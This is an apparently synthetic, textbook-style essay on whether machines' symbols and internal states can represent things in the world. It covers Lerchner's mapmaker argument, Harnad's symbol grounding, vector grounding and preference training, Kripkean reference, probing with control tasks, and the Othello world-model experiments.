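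A female cricket can find a male without anything like an internal map, by walking towards his song. Her ears are on her front legs, and a tube joins them, so sound reaches each eardrum from inside the body as well as from outside. At the pitch of the male's song, the sounds combine so that the eardrum on his side vibrates more strongly, and she turns towards that side. Barbara Webb, a robotics researcher, built robots that find the song on similar principles. We can explain how they do this without supposing that anything inside them calculates where the male is.

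Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, defends the related view that organisms encounter the world through what matters to them, and that in basic minds these encounters need no representational content. He thinks language coordinates with such encounters but does not create them.

The stomach example is a good objection to any theory that explains falsehood by function alone, but it is less effective against theories that also require a state to correspond to something in the world. When researchers rewarded sleeping mice each time a certain place cell fired, the mice later headed directly for the corresponding place. Hutto and Myin could describe this as a skilled response shaped by the cell's history. But the explanation still depends on which place the cell corresponds to, and that is all many scientists mean when they say the cell represents the place.

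### Lerchner's mapmaker

A recent argument gives interpreters a much larger role. Alexander Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that without an interpreter there is no computation, only physics. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but the paper carries a disclaimer that its conclusions are his own. His argument has five main steps:

1. A physical system performs a computation only under a mapping from its physical states to abstract ones. If the system goes from p to p′ while the computation goes from A to A′, the mapping f must give f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′.
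2. At the scale of brains and computers, physics is continuous and does not come already divided into symbols.
3. The abstract states are concepts, and only a being with experiences can form concepts.
4. The mapping is therefore not in the machine. It belongs to an active, experiencing being, whom Lerchner calls the *mapmaker*.
5. Computation therefore presupposes experience, so it cannot be what produces it.

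To support the second step, Lerchner distinguishes *discretization* from *alphabetization*. A transistor may settle at 5 volts for purely physical reasons, which is discretization. Alphabetization is the further act of treating that state as the symbol 1. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. Lerchner likewise says that an analog clock is only moving metal until someone maps the angles of its hands to times of day. By the same reasoning, a thermograph would be only moving metal and ink until someone mapped its trace to temperatures.

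Lerchner supports the fourth step with what he calls the *melody paradox*, in which a device steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. With one decoding key, the sequence is a melody. With others, it is the same melody backwards, a stream of stock prices or noise. Nothing in the voltages makes any of these keys the correct one, so he concludes that the device has no computation of its own.

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that we can define computation without mentioning representation, by looking at which states a mechanism's own organisation distinguishes. Lerchner replies that someone still has to group those states into a finite alphabet. He gives a similar answer to people who think neural networks no longer use symbols. A computer stores each of a network's activations in one of a finite number of formats that engineers defined, even though the activations may look continuous.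 He grants that sensors and robot arms can connect symbols to things outside the machine, but he does not grant that this gives the machine experience.

He concludes that running a program could not make any system conscious, but he leaves open the possibility that an artificial system with the right physical constitution could be conscious.

At least five papers have responded to Lerchner, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepMind Scientist's Paper Claims AI Can Simulate Consciousness*. *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts Lerchner's argument in full and adds conditions that a mapmaker must meet. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jäger agreed with Lerchner but thought others had already made the argument, according to Spider's Web's *Świadomość AI to iluzja. Naukowiec Google'a podważa opowiastki bogoli* (2026). Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*,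 also agree with Lerchner and trace his ideas back to Searle and to Alfred Korzybski, who warned in 1933 that a map is not the territory it depicts.

According to IBTimes UK, Real Morality published a rebuttal objecting that the argument rests on a contestable theory of meaning. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2026), responding to a different article in *Could AI become conscious?*, also thinks that current systems are not conscious and that it is "a stretch" to call AI consciousness impossible in principle.

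### Does the pattern need a describer?

Lerchner is right that a description needs someone to give it, but the thing described need not depend on that person. A hill would have the same slopes if no one had drawn a contour map of it. Lerchner would agree about the hill, so the question is whether a computation is more like the map or the slopes.

In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of some data that is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. For example, temperatures taken every minute for a week make a list of 10,080 numbers. If the air warmed and cooled in a similar way each day, the list could be described more briefly by one daily curve and the departures from it. The daily rhythm is then a real pattern in the data, even though people have to decide how to write the curve down.

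The grouping of voltages does not depend on the person interpreting them, because the next part of the system groups them by how it responds to them. In one common family of computer chips, a gate treats every input above 2.0 volts alike and every input below 0.8 volts alike. A rise from 2.1 to 2.2 volts at the input leaves the output in the same state because of how the gate works, whether or not anyone knows what the computer is for. Similarly, a thermostat's switch stays closed whether the room is at 12 or 13 °C.

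This grouping leaves something open, as a simple gate shows. Its output is high only when both inputs are high:

| Inputs | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

In the third column the gate computes AND, because the result is 1 only if both inputs are 1. In the last column it computes OR, because the result is 1 if at least one input is 1. Physics doesn't determine which label to use. But if the gate controls a valve that opens on a high output, the valve opens in the same circumstances under both labels. Lerchner's argument holds for the labels, but it doesn't show that a mapmaker has to create the groups or the relations between them.

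The melody paradox is weaker than it looks for a related reason. Like Putnam's rock, Lerchner's device is easy to match because it has only one sequence of states. If it is wired to a loudspeaker, it plays the melody in one direction and not the other, and the stock-price key explains nothing it does.

Bishop and Nasuto answer this kind of reply. They accept that theories like Piccinini's are an advance because they tie computation to real mechanisms. But they argue that someone must still decide what counts as one state, where the system ends (whether it includes the loudspeaker, for example) and how to map its states to abstract ones. However, biologists describing an organism's metabolism also have to decide where the organism ends and which chemical differences matter. If these decisions don't make metabolism depend on the biologist, similar decisions don't by themselves make computation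 depend on the engineer.

Learning and evolution raise a further difficulty for the idea that someone must decide what a representation stands for. A heating controller that learns when to start the boiler comes to treat some mornings alike, although nobody specified which ones. Engineers choose how a neural network stores its numbers, but training determines which inputs it responds to in similar ways. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon argued in his 2021 article "How Molecules Became Signs" that we can understand the origin of signs through molecular evolution, without taking an outside observer's perspective.

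Lerchner anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that an algorithm can find clusters in data, but says that a cluster is only "a compressed address" until experience turns it into a concept. He also denies that his mapmaker is a little person inside the head, because he takes it to be the whole organism. He says the organism's metabolism filters its surroundings into discrete states, without the organism choosing how to divide them.

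This reply allows that physical processes can be divided into distinct states without a describer, at least in living things. Lerchner then needs a reason why selection or training couldn't produce such a division elsewhere, and in the third step he gives one by defining a concept as partly made up of experience. Anyone who accepts that definition will agree that computation in his sense presupposes experience. But people who think the right organisation could produce experience are unlikely to accept the definition, and the rest of the argument gives them little reason to.

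He also points out that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because of what the voltage stands for. Likewise, a neuron fires because of the voltage across its membrane. Lerchner thinks experience has physical effects in brains because it is part of their physical make-up. That may be so, but it is a separate claim about brains that doesn't follow from the nature of symbols.

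### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these disputes are about what goes on inside animals and machines. Experiments can test whether a cricket has a state that corresponds to the male's position and could use it to reach him by a new route. They can also test which differences between inputs don't affect a network's later layers. Whether experience requires a particular kind of physical constitution is also a question of fact, but there is no agreed test for it.

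Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Hutto and Myin can accept everything Millikan believes about how bee dances evolved and how bees respond to them, and still disagree with her about whether the dances are representations. The dances may not qualify if a representation must have truth conditions like those of a sentence, but they do if it is a signal whose match with the world explains why its users succeed. Millikan still needs to show why a signal that fails is also false, and Hutto and Myin need to show how creatures whose minds had no content learned to speak.

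Shea and Egan both consider what a state corresponds to, how the system uses it and what task it helps with. Shea holds that a state with the right combination of these features has content, while Egan treats talk of content as a convenient way to summarise those features for people with a certain question. They differ more seriously about cases like the frog. Shea looks for the content that best explains the animal's success, whereas Egan calls the search for a single correct answer "something of a fool's errand".

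Suppose a stranger tests the weather station's thermograph fifty years later and finds that the pen was always three degrees too high. She may say that the line had been wrong about that Thursday ever since the pen drew it. A companion might say that the line was only ink until she read it, and that if she had trusted the scale, the first mistake would have been hers. They would agree about the coil, the pen, the printed numbers and the temperature that night, and no further measurement at the station could settle who was right.

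## How could a machine's symbols come to stand for things in the world?

An automatic weather station can print the word "frost" whenever its sensor reads below zero. People who read the printout know what frost is, but the station's computer handles the word as a string of numbers, and it would run just as well if the programmer had chosen any other word. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how a machine's symbols could mean something to the machine itself, instead of getting their meaning from the people who read them.

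### The Chinese Room and the dictionary

Harnad built on a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book, copies the characters it specifies and passes them back. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also matches symbols by their shape, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

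Some critics replied that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that even if he memorised the rule book and did all the work in his head, he still wouldn't know what the characters meant. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle answered that the cameras would only pass more symbols into the room, and that he wouldn't know they came from cameras.

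Harnad restated Searle's point as a problem about learning. Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A person who speaks English might eventually succeed, as scholars have in deciphering some ancient scripts, by drawing on English and on knowledge of what people tend to write about. Someone with no first language would keep going from one set of characters to another without learning what any of them meant. Harnad thought that a computer with only symbols was in the same position.

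A very small dictionary shows how the circle works:

| Word | Words in its definition |
|---|---|
| frost | ice, cold |
| ice | water, cold |
| water | ice, hot |
| cold | hot |
| hot | cold |

Suppose we can learn a word once we know every word in its definition. If we start with no words, we can't learn any of the five words. If we start with "cold", we can learn "hot" but nothing more, because "ice" and "water" are each defined using the other. If we start with "cold" and "ice", we can learn all the rest.

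The pattern of definitions also doesn't determine what the words mean. We can read "ice" as water, "water" as ice, "cold" as hot, "hot" as cold and "frost" as steam. Every line of the table still makes sense, since steam has to do with water and heat. This is Newman's problem about structure again. A longer dictionary may allow fewer such readings, but a learner with no other source of information would have no reason to think any of the words was about the weather.

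Harnad and colleagues analysed real dictionaries in the same way in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008). They removed words that the remaining words could define, until only a core was left. According to *Hierarchies in Dictionary Definition Space* (2009), this core contains about 10 per cent of the words. Its words are more concrete than the rest, and people learn them earlier. Usually a smaller set of words is enough to define all the others, as in the table, where the core has four words but only two are needed. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding the smallest such set in general. Harnad later estimated that the smallest set for a dictionary has about 1,000 words.

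This result shows that a learner must get some words from outside the dictionary, but not that those words must come from the senses. The 2008 paper mentions innate grounding as another possibility for people.

### Icons and categories

Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of symbols to the senses through two kinds of non-symbolic representation. An *iconic* representation is an analog copy of the pattern that an object produces on the senses, such as the shape a horse projects onto the eye. It lets us judge how alike two things look. A *categorical* representation keeps only the features that distinguish one category from others, so we can tell that something is a horse. The name "horse" is connected to the categorical representation. A thermograph's line resembles an iconic representation because it follows every rise and fall in temperature, while a frost alarm resembles a categorical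 one.

Once some names have this connection, others can get their meaning from combinations of them. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes. That person could then identify a zebra the first time they saw one.

Harnad thought neural networks were well suited to learning which features distinguish a category. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that, in his view, a network alone could link names to objects but could not combine the names systematically. He therefore proposed a hybrid, in which a network connects the basic names to the senses and a symbol system builds on those names.

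Harnad's proposal resembles the robot that Searle had already rejected. Harnad replied that sensing isn't symbol manipulation. Searle can do the computer's work by following rules, but to do the work of an eye he would have to see.

Connecting symbols to the senses does not solve the disjunction problem, since a cow on a dark night might also trigger a categorical representation of horses. Harnad later put more weight on what the system can do. On this view, a person's word "apple" is directly grounded if they can recognise and handle apples.

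### An octopus on the line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about *language models*, neural networks that learn from text to predict what comes next. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that islander's place.

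The octopus keeps up the conversation for a while. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and that she has only some sticks, and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller thought the octopus couldn't help her, because it had never been able to connect the words "bear" and "stick" with anything.

They defined meaning as a relation M between expressions, E, and the things speakers intend to communicate with them, I:

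M ⊆ E × I

M is a set of pairs, each consisting of an expression and an intention. The octopus has observed only the expressions. Bender and Koller argued that it could not work out the intentions, however many expressions it observed.

They also tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced no useful advice. GPT-2 couldn't correctly complete "Three plus five equals" either, and they argued that this problem was beyond any model that learns only from text. That prediction failed within the year, when OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only from text, was given a few examples and got every two-digit addition in its developers' test right. Later models also give sensible advice in response to the bear message.

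Bender and Koller meant their argument to apply to any amount of text, so the thought experiment isn't easily defended by pointing out that the octopus had overheard only two people, while GPT-3 had processed a great deal of writing by people who had met bears. Their claim about meaning could still be true, since a correct sum doesn't show that a model has worked out what anyone intended. But they lost their evidence for it, because they had chosen the bear and the sum as cases where a lack of meaning would become obvious.

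### Vectors in place of symbols

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend the opposite conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026; preprint 2023). A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. It then transforms these vectors step by step to predict the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether such vectors can be about frost or uranium, or only about patterns in text.

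They find that researchers use "grounding" for five different connections:

| Kind of grounding | What the representation connects to | An example for "frost" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing in the world | The frost on a field |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations in the same system | A memory of white grass |
| Relational | Other representations of the same sort | The words "ice" and "cold" |
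| Communicative | What another speaker means | Two gardeners agreeing on what counts as a frost |
| Epistemic | Stored knowledge | An entry in a weather database |

Only referential grounding connects symbols directly to the world. A memory of white grass and a database entry are themselves representations, so we still have to explain how they come to be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore reject Harnad's sensorimotor solution as incomplete. They make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in how we reason with them.

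One account of referential grounding borrows two conditions from teleosemantics. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and training, learning or evolution must have selected the state because it carries that information.

A model that has only processed text can meet the information condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. Gardeners mention frost in connection with clear nights and dead seedlings because frost comes on clear nights and kills seedlings. Word order can also reflect the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that people's practice of referring to things leaves traces in the relations between words, which training can turn into stable numerical relations inside a model.

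This link is long, and it is unreliable because people also write false things about frost. It would fail Dretske's requirement that a signal make its subject certain, but it would meet Scarantino's weaker requirement if the model's state made some fact about frost more probable.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also depend on indirect links to things in the world. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because other people have told us about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that a text-trained model differs substantially from biological organisms because it depends entirely on such links.

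### Training for accuracy

Information is easy to find, so most of the disagreement concerns selection. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements about its answers. In a common method called *direct preference optimisation*, a judge compares two answers to the same question. If w is the answer the judge prefers and l is the one the judge rejects, training changes the model so as to reduce

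−log σ(β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here p is the model's current probability of giving an answer, p₀ is its probability before this training, β is a positive constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start, p equals p₀, so the part in square brackets is zero and the whole expression is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the part in brackets becomes log 4. If β is 0.5, the expression then falls to about 0.41.

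Suppose the judges consider only whether an answer is true. They prefer "Water freezes at 0 °C" to "Water freezes at 10 °C", and they judge answers to thousands of other questions the same way. Internal states that help the model produce true answers will tend to survive this training. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives those states the function of carrying information about the world, and that they misrepresent it when they lead the model to a false answer. A model can make many mistakes and still have states with this function.

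However, nothing in the formula refers to water. The facts affect training only through the judge's choice of w and l. Cojocariu accepts that referential grounding is the right kind to look for, but objects that this history of selection gets its link to the world from the human raters. In his view, language can give a system concepts about grounding but not grounding itself. In a related argument, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that a model trained only on prediction represents statistics about which words occur together, and that further training redirects its states towards human beliefs. The paper adds that a system can be competent at tasks involving the world without having states directed at the world.

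The difference matters when the judges are wrong. If they all believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will favour that false answer. The relevant state has then failed if its function is to track the facts, but succeeded if its function is to track what the judges believe. When the judges are right, both descriptions fit equally well, much as "food" and "worm-like shape" both fit the toad's prey-detecting cells.

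Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that when judges look things up, the model's success depends on the facts as well as on the judges' opinions. This answer is stronger for tasks in which opinion plays little part. For example, developers also train models to write computer programs that have to pass a test. A program that doesn't sort a list correctly will fail a good test even if everyone involved believes it works. Although people write the test, they don't decide whether the program passes.

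The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod (2024) raised a different objection. Models were already impressive before this further training, so he finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether they have content. The reply is that ability and content are separate, since a simple animal can have internal states with content and a complicated machine might lack them. This answers his objection, but it also means that we couldn't tell from a model's performance whether its states had content.

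Some argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may sometimes be enough to make a model's states stand for things in the world. People can describe one cold night in thousands of different sentences. A model that tracked the night's weather could predict many of these sentences without memorising each one, so training would favour states that tracked the weather. They think this is most plausible where strict rules govern the text, as in records of a board game. Researchers have found that a network trained on such records has states that track the board.

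Because the account depends on history, it has its own version of Swampman. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same numbers that make up a trained model. The new model would give the same answers as the original, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would have no content, because nothing had selected them. The states of an ordinary copy would presumably have content, since training explains why the copy contains those numbers.

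### Cameras and bodies

Some researchers argue that text and the right training can be enough to connect a model's words with things, even without a camera or a body. They also argue that having a camera or a body is not enough to make that connection.

CLIP, a system that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match photographs with their captions. Its training rewarded only correct matches, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states gained the function of representing anything beyond the pictures and captions. The contrast with language models isn't entirely convincing. If keeping track of the weather can help a language model predict sentences about a cold night, keeping track of which animals are in a photograph could help CLIP match it with a caption.

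There is a clearer argument that giving a machine a body does not make its symbols stand for things. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps, and a separate controller carries them out. If the robot drops a cup, nothing in the language model changes. Attaching the model to a robot therefore gives its internal states no new history of selection.

In a 2026 post about the paper, the authors discuss newer robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these models on images, language, the positions of the robot's own parts and sequences of movements. Training can then favour an internal state because it helps the robot pick up a cup. The authors consider such a state a good candidate for being about the cup because of this training, not simply because the robot has an arm.

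Systems that use tools raise a further question about which part has the content. Suppose a language model looks up tonight's forecast, saves it in a file, runs a program to estimate the risk of frost and writes a warning. The forecast might be represented in the model, in the file or only in the whole process. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

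A model's states might have content that doesn't correspond to human concepts. Training selects whatever helps with prediction or reward, and this might be a feature of the world for which we have no word. A state that we describe as a confused version of "frost" or "cold" could then be an accurate representation of something else, and our description would make it look mistaken.

### Does indirect grounding need direct grounding?

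*Vector Grounding?* (2023) is Harnad's short commentary on the 2023 preprint, mainly on its abstract. Harnad said he had skimmed the preprint and thought the authors were discussing something other than what he had meant by symbol grounding.

Harnad agrees that people can learn most words indirectly. Someone blind from birth can learn a great deal about colour from what sighted people say. But Harnad argues that this works only because the blind person already has words grounded in touch, hearing and action. Similarly, people who have only read about uranium have handled metal, felt heat and been ill. A language model that has learned only from text has no words grounded in this way, so in his view its indirect grounding is "circling endlessly from meaningless symbol to meaningless symbol".

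He doesn't think replacing symbols with vectors helps, because the numbers in a vector are also symbols that a computer manipulates by their form. He would expect more from a robot that learned to recognise and handle things for itself, if over a lifetime it could do everything people can do.

Part of this disagreement comes from two different uses of "grounding". Harnad asks what would make a word mean something *to* a system, and he says he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" is. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a system's states can be about things without an interpreter, and they say this doesn't require understanding or consciousness. A state in an insect's visual system might be about an edge even if nothing means anything to the insect.

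Harnad's dictionary argument still raises a difficulty for their account. If a model's only contact with frost is the word "frost" and the words around it, they have to explain why the word doesn't mean steam. They can appeal to causes, because frost, not steam, led gardeners to write the sentences containing the word. That explains why the model's state is connected with frost, but it doesn't give the model a way to recognise frost, which Harnad requires.

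Two commenters on the Coelho Mollo and Millière post reject the whole approach. Wolfgang Stegemann argues that no causal relation, however complicated, can amount to meaning. A thermometer's reading corresponds to the temperature, but the thermometer doesn't understand temperature. Wojciech Kryszak compares a language model to a simple industrial controller, which adjusts a heater according to how far the temperature is from its target. Engineers also choose the controller's settings because those settings lead to successful behaviour, so he asks how the model differs.

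The authors don't claim that models understand anything, so Stegemann's point about understanding doesn't contradict them. Stegemann's stronger claim, that causes and functions can't explain aboutness either, would apply to brains as much as to machines. Kryszak himself asks how the electrical and chemical processes in our heads acquire meaning. His controller is the more useful challenge, because it seems to meet both of the authors' conditions. They could accept that it has very simple content, or follow Shea and require that attributing content explain something that describing the mechanism doesn't.

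### How words inherit their reference

So far the dispute has been about a model's internal states, but the words it produces may refer to things for a different reason. In lectures in 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers through a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby, and other people pick up the name from them and pass it on. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still use the name to refer to him, although that description fits thousands of people.

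Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* As with Putnam's ant and Churchill, if ants happened to trace what looked like a sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in the sand, it wouldn't refer to him. A language model's use of the name "Peano", however, is connected with people's use of it, because the model produces the name after training on text in which people used it to write about him. On this view, a model doesn't need to have seen Peano or be able to recognise him to refer to him, and most people who use his name couldn't recognise him either.

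Steffen Koch also argues from Kripke's theory that models can inherit reference from their training text, at least for proper names and some general terms.

Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would have started a new chain. It isn't clear whether a language model can intend to use words as earlier speakers did. Mandelkern and Linzen think that much depends on this and on whether a model can count as a member of our linguistic community. One could reply that the requirement is only meant to rule out new uses like the aardvark's name, and that a model trained to continue our use of words isn't making up a new one.

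Kripke's condition may not be enough even for people. In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo intended to use the name as others did, but he misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island that has the name today. So the later use of a word can change its reference as well as pass it on.

Another explanation is that a machine's symbols get their meaning from its designers' intentions. The manufacturer of a thermograph decides that a certain height on the sheet stands for 24 °C, and the people who build a chatbot intend its output to be English. The word "frost" in a chatbot's answer would then refer to frost for the same reason as the word on the weather station's printout. This explanation avoids the question of whether a model has intentions, but it gives the words only derived content, meaning content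 that comes from the designers. It also works better for general words than for names. If a model writes about a village called Ashford, its designers may never have heard of the place, and their intention that the model use English doesn't determine which Ashford the name refers to.

New names are harder to explain in either of these ways. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) discuss the view that language models only pass on meaning from human writing, as a library or a printing press does. They point out that models can apparently introduce names of their own. Suppose someone uploads measurements of a hailstorm that nobody has named, and the model calls it "Agnes" and uses that name in its analysis. No earlier speaker used "Agnes" for the storm, and no designer had it in mind. We could say the name refers only once the user accepts it, or take the case as evidence that the model has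 something like an intention to refer.

A machine's words can refer to something without its internal states being about that thing, and vice versa. A frost alarm may contain a state that is about frost without producing any words. A language model could write "There will be frost tonight", with "frost" referring to frost as it does in a forecaster's report, even if the internal state that produced the sentence tracked only which words tend to follow "a clear, still evening".

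## What do probes and interventions show about a network's internal states?

A language model's sentence about frost might depend on an internal state that tracks the weather, or on one that tracks only which words tend to follow others. Researchers can investigate this directly because they can record every number a network computes and change any of them mid-run. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau contrasts this with research on living brains, where studying a handful of neurons can take five years. He thinks many questions about how networks work come down to what information a network has and what information it uses.

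### Training a probe

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called an *activation*. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from these activations. To test whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs, they run the network on sentences whose words people have already labelled, and store the layer's activation for each word. They fit the probe to most of these examples without changing the network, much as they would calibrate a thermograph against known temperatures. Then they count how many of the remaining examples the probe labels correctly.

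The simplest probes are linear and work like the weighted sums that neuroscientists use as decoders. Suppose two units in a network carry x and y, each of which is 0 or 1, and we want to know whether exactly one of them is 1. This is the pattern of the face and house cells again, and no choice of weights gets all four cases right. A linear probe can manage three, for instance by answering "yes" whenever x + y is above 0.5. A nonlinear probe could instead calculate

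max(0, x + y) − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1)

| x | y | Exactly one is 1? | Linear probe's answer | Nonlinear probe's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes (wrong) | 0 |

The nonlinear probe is always right, so the two units contain the information, though not in a form that a simple probe can use. But the nonlinear probe itself combines x with y, which neither unit does, and we can't tell from its perfect score whether anything in the network also combines them.

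### Random labels as a control

This problem gets worse as probes get stronger. If a layer's activations are different for every input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from them, given enough examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring this effect with what they called a *control task*.

They studied ELMo, a language model that produces a list of numbers for each word in a sentence. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random. "Frost" might become a preposition, and it would then count as a preposition wherever it occurred. Nothing that ELMo had learned about grammar could help with these labels, so a probe could get them right only by recognising the word and remembering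 its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Hidden units are the intermediate results that a nonlinear probe calculates before producing its output. The three probes are almost equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one is nearly as good at learning nonsense labels, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The layer that looks better can also depend on the measure used. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy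 may have been higher on the first layer only because that layer made individual words easier to recognise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using control tasks as that baseline. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best possible model for the control task therefore just memorises each word's label, which makes it an odd standard of comparison for a task that depends on context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the message needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. Random labels need a long message because it has to list them word by word. The claimed advantage of this measure is that researchers don't have to adjust the probe's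 size to get a sensible result.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe might rely on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead the model to recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far along a state was. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position. On a measure where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

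*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, takes high selectivity to mean that the network genuinely encodes the property. That is reasonable if "encodes" means that the property is much easier to read off than an arbitrary one. But high selectivity doesn't show that the network uses the property. To show that, researchers have to intervene on the network's internal states.

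### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known experiment to combine probes with interventions uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show a disc's current colour, because later moves may have flipped the disc several times.

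In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the kind used in language models to continue such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square that is empty at the start, and its training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. The researchers gave it neither the rules nor any description of a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. It hadn't simply memorised games, since its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

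They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. They also trained probes on a network with random weights and on one trained on about 112,000 championship games. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes misclassified at each network's best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
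| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Even the probes on the untrained network did much better than always answering "empty", which would be wrong for 47 per cent of squares. This isn't surprising, since a random network still passes on some information about which moves it received. Knowing which squares were filled but guessing the colour of each disc at random would give an error rate of about 23.5 per cent, and the linear probes hardly improved on this for any of the networks.

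The nonlinear probes had an error rate of 25.4% on the untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one. If the probe had worked out the board from the moves by itself, it should have done as well on the untrained network. Training had evidently put the colours into a more accessible form. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its account of the experiment that the probe might still have done the last part of the calculation.

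### Editing the board

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations to change the probe's output for one square at a time. For example, if the probe classified E6 as holding a white disc, they calculated how a small change in each number of the activation would affect that output, then adjusted the numbers step by step until the probe classified the disc as black. They did this at a middle layer and every later layer, because otherwise the later layers partly restored the original board. Then they had the network predict the next move.

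Flipping E6 makes some moves legal and others illegal. The researchers took as many of the network's most probable moves as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, because no game in its training data could have led to one.

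These edits had a specific effect, like the current that shifted the monkeys' judgements of motion. They led the network to the moves that would be right if the board had changed exactly as the probe's output indicated, rather than merely disrupting its play.

### Mine and yours

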